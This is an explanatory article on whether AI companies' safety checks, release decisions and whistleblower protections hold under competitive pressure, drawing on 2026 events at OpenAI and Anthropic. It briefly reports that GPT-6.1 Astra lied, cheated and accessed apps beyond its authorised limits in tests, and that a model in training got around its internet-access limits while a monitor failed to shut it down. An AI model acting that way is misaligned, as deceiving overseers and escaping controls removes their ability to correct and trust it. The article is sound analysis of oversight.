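Staff at several companies have described the same outside pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signers wanted the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace, and they didn't accuse any company of skipping a test.

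Long hours are weak evidence that a company's checks fail, because companies with good checks can have exhausted staff too. Suppose that 80% of AI companies with weak checks exhaust their staff, and so do 70% of those with strong checks. Someone who starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to have either should raise the probability of weak checks from 50% to only 53% after learning that its staff are exhausted. An executive decision to refuse the safety team's request for more testing time would be stronger evidence. If that happens at 40% of the companies with weak checks and 5% of the others, learning of a refusal would alone raise the probability from 50% to 89%.

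The percentages are invented, but they show why another ten interviews with tired engineers would add so little. They would show that the exhaustion is widespread, which she may already believe, but leave her almost as unsure about the company and legal checks.

Strong checks can make a safety team work longer hours than it would at a company that ignores it. If nobody can launch a model until the team has finished, and the launch date is close, the team may work through the night.

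The clearest known case of pressure apparently overriding a check was at OpenAI, where executives reportedly answered a warning about security by citing the release schedule.

### Who can delay a release

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reports in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on them. When a company is under pressure, the parts of a framework that matter are those that set who decides, how a worried employee reaches that person, and whether a rival's conduct can loosen the rules.

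Under OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he appoints then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Employees can report suspected violations under a company policy on raising concerns. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the board shortly before October 2026. He has written that rapid progress in AI carries a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The same article credits David Robinson, who resigned over the company's pace, with leading the drafting of the current framework, so he presumably knew its rules well and still thought they weren't enough.

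Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, requires internal governance bodies to find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases a model with dangerous abilities. The framework concentrates on tests and safeguards, so a worried employee would mostly rely on Google's general channels for reporting problems.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, made a firmer promise than its current one. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, relies heavily on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside reviews. In its log of changes, Anthropic notes that it can still pause development when it thinks this appropriate, even if the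 policy doesn't require it. Any company can do that, and it gives an employee who wants a delay no commitment to cite.

The change to staff reporting is more useful. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting violations and preventing retaliation, with more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might break the rules. That helps because an engineer who sees a colleague take a shortcut often won't know whether it counts as a violation. But there may be no violation to report if a team completes every test the policy requires but does them all badly.

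All three companies have made their safety commitments depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has promised to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google has warned that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. When the company rewrote the policy, it promised to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, so the promise would not apply if it thought it was level with its rivals.

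These clauses let competition weaken a company's checks without the company breaking its own rules. Suppose three companies each promise two weeks of testing unless a rival tests for less. If one cuts its tests to a week, the other two can do the same and truthfully report that they kept to their policies. In the race model, too, each team's precautions depend on how close its rival is.

The argument for the clauses is that a company that holds back alone may lose customers to a careless rival without making anyone safer. A company might also abandon a promise that ignores competitors the first time it is seriously tested, since it can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI's conditions are a reasonable compromise because they require the company to admit publicly that it is lowering a standard. They would work better if someone outside the company decided whether the conditions were met.

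How a company organises its safety staff also affects whose concerns are heard. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each type of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In the reorganisation that Chen announced, Jain reported to Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for both research and safety. The aim, as quoted by TNW, was a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

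Safety staff who sit close to the researchers may hear about a problem weeks earlier. They may also find it harder to object, because the vice president who hears their objection has research goals to meet as well. Frimpong lists scattered responsibility as one way oversight can lose its influence, but he stresses that competition doesn't make this inevitable and that some companies may keep strong oversight. OpenAI's next big launch gave some indication of whether its oversight stayed strong.

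### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorised limits and report its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

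The timing of this cancellation makes it good evidence that a check can hold under pressure. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month and two more models the week before, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls "breakneck". The company then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had expected the model to be a major improvement.

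But customers would have noticed the faults, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A harder case would be a model that works well for customers but does badly on a safety test for weapons knowledge.

The cancellation also doesn't prove that the tests were thorough, since a short test can catch an obvious fault and miss a subtle one. Some checks failed at OpenAI that year. The company strengthened its security after the attack on Hugging Face, but a model in training later got around the limits on its internet access. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but the system only alerted staff. Competition may not have caused that failure, since engineers with plenty of time also make mistakes.

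### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's delay came much earlier in a model's development. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

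Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models' capabilities to alignment and other safety projects. The move may matter more than the delay, which ends in January, because these employees can keep finding problems after that if they stay in their new posts.

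*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026).

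Both figures can be true, because pre-training is only one part of the work and research continues during the delay. A method discovered in December can still go into the January run. A company could therefore lose six weeks against a competitor at one stage while the most dangerous models arrived almost when they would have anyway. The six-week figure is more relevant for judging whether executives will give something up for safety. The three-day forecast matters more to outsiders who hope the delay will give governments time to prepare, and three days would not help them.

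Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's commitments, an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He estimates that if the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and its makers favour a much longer pause. That might bias them towards calling a company's concession small, but they also praised the waiting period.

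Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported, though other news could have moved them. The common argument that a listed company can't risk slowing down would be stronger if the price had fallen.

Amodei sees decisions like this as part of a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that candidates often choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company that races to build superintelligence in order to set a good example also encourages others to race. Both effects could be real, and Amodei's recruitment stories can't show which is larger.

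The delay shows that Anthropic's leadership can resist competitive pressure, but not that a safety team could have forced the same decision on a reluctant chief executive. It also may not have made the winter easier for staff. If Anthropic starts six weeks late but keeps its planned release date, it has to cut six weeks from the later stages, when sprints and final safety tests happen. And a transfer to a safety project could be a welcome change or another forced reassignment, depending on whether the person had a choice.

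### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni within days of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

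Korbak said his managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

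The disagreement is mainly about what they shared. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI as its chief futurist in July, doesn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret. But he argued that the type of information matters a great deal in judging whether such a damaging step was justified, 爱范儿 reports. For example, a summary of how well a monitoring system works could help an evaluator without harming anyone, while a description of how to get past that system could help an attacker. OpenAI has not explained which of these the case resembles, and it may have legal or security reasons for not doing so.

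Korbak's account implies that OpenAI punished someone for cooperating with a check it had set up itself, while OpenAI's account implies that it enforced a rule any company with dangerous secrets needs. A neutral person could probably settle this quickly by reading the messages and the instructions Korbak had received.

The dismissals may weaken the check no matter who is right. The three fear that the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who doesn't know what was allowed will be overly cautious, and may tell an evaluator less than the company would permit. OpenAI could limit this by publishing a rule on what staff may tell approved evaluators without asking first.

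Such a rule is becoming more important because companies are letting evaluators in. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei writes that they have since begun work, and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. METR has also interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied its internal data, from which it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators with this kind of access could ask a tester whether she had enough time, but they could put little trust in her answer if she thought she might lose her job over it.

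The dismissals are relevant to whether OpenAI's checks work, but they are poor evidence that competition weakened those checks, because neither side's account involves a launch date.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most relevant American law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, for example by loosening it to match a rival, they have to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

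The law also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but doesn't have to prove it.

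The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it can leave out an engineer who maintains the servers and notices that someone has switched off a monitor. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but doesn't list newspapers or private organisations like METR. Korbak would therefore struggle to use it to defend messages to METR, whatever they contained, though he might have other claims.

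The internal channel is also slow compared with a launch. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, send each reporting employee a monthly update, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly. OpenAI announced three models in September 2026. A concern raised on September 1 could reach the directors after all three were out, unless a manager passed it up sooner.

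The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States who act together over working conditions, which can include talking to the press. It excludes supervisors. Because the law concerns workers' own conditions, an engineer and her colleagues could rely on it to protest against 90-hour weeks, but much less easily to protest that the tests were too short.

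In the EU, companies can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following a code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, while Meta refused. Of all these rules, the code's measures on risk culture come closest to covering pressure on safety staff. Signatories commit to give the people who manage severe risks enough resources, to let staff challenge decisions, and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. One sign of a healthy culture that the code suggests is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The code also expects companies to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against those who report severe risks to the authorities.

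A company could meet much of this with a slide presentation and an annual questionnaire, so much depends on how closely European officials look. The code also gives individual workers no grounds to sue. Their protection comes from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which extends to breaches of the AI Act. It covers former employees and contractors, and sometimes people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent. Companies have up to three months to tell the person who made a report what they have done about it. But most staff of the American companies work outside the EU, as do Google DeepMind's employees in London.

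| What a worker reports | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-hour week | Not covered | Not covered, though national law may help |
| Two days of testing instead of six, where no rule sets a minimum | Covered only if the worker reasonably sees a danger of catastrophe | Covered only if the worker reasonably suspects a breach of EU law |
| A skipped test that the company's published framework requires | Covered for safety staff | Covered if the AI Act required the test |
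| A specific danger of mass harm | Covered for safety staff | Covered if it involves a breach of EU law |

The second row describes the most common complaint about rushed work, and it has the weakest protection. California's law holds companies to their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company that promises 15 days of testing breaks the law if it stops after five, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised only "appropriate" testing.

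A federal bill could fill part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect workers across the country who report serious dangers from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. The danger would have to be substantial and specific, so tiredness or a shortened test would not be enough on its own. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in early January 2027.

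In his November essay, Amodei proposes a wider law, with compulsory risk assessments, testing by government or licensed organisations, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all three. Such a law would depend less on individual courage, because an evaluator could see that a test had been shortened even if nobody reported it.

The main danger of a federal law is that it could override stronger state rules. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. In the November essay, Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. "Most" is open to interpretation, and workers in California would want to know whether it includes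 the areas SB 53 protects.

### Records that would show whether checks hold

The companies already have most of the records an investigator would need. For each release, the test plan would show how many days the safety team expected to have, and the time stamps on the results would show how many it got. If the team planned for ten days but got five in the week after a rival's launch, more efficient automated tests would be a poor explanation for the shortened testing.

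The number of testers would help too, if it came with the number of models they had to test. An investigator would also want to know how many testers left or moved to product work during the year.

The most informative record would be a list of every request for more time and its outcome. Suppose a company made 12 releases and its safety team asked to delay five of them. If executives agreed to four of the delays, the check works most of the time, though the one refusal deserves a close look. If they agreed to only one, the team has just an advisory role.

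A company where nobody asked for a delay is harder to judge, because its tests may have gone well or its staff may have learned not to ask. The anonymous surveys that the EU code suggests could help distinguish between these cases, provided the company publishes the response rate as well as the answers.

If a company published all its records immediately, rivals could work out its schedule, attackers could learn which weaknesses it had found, and staff might stop putting warnings in writing. Instead, evaluators with permanent access could see the full records and, a few months later, publish totals for planned and actual testing days, requests for delay, and how many of those requests executives granted. Anthropic could try this first, since it already has evaluators inside. Its forthcoming model would make a good test because the delay in pre-training gives outsiders a date to count from.
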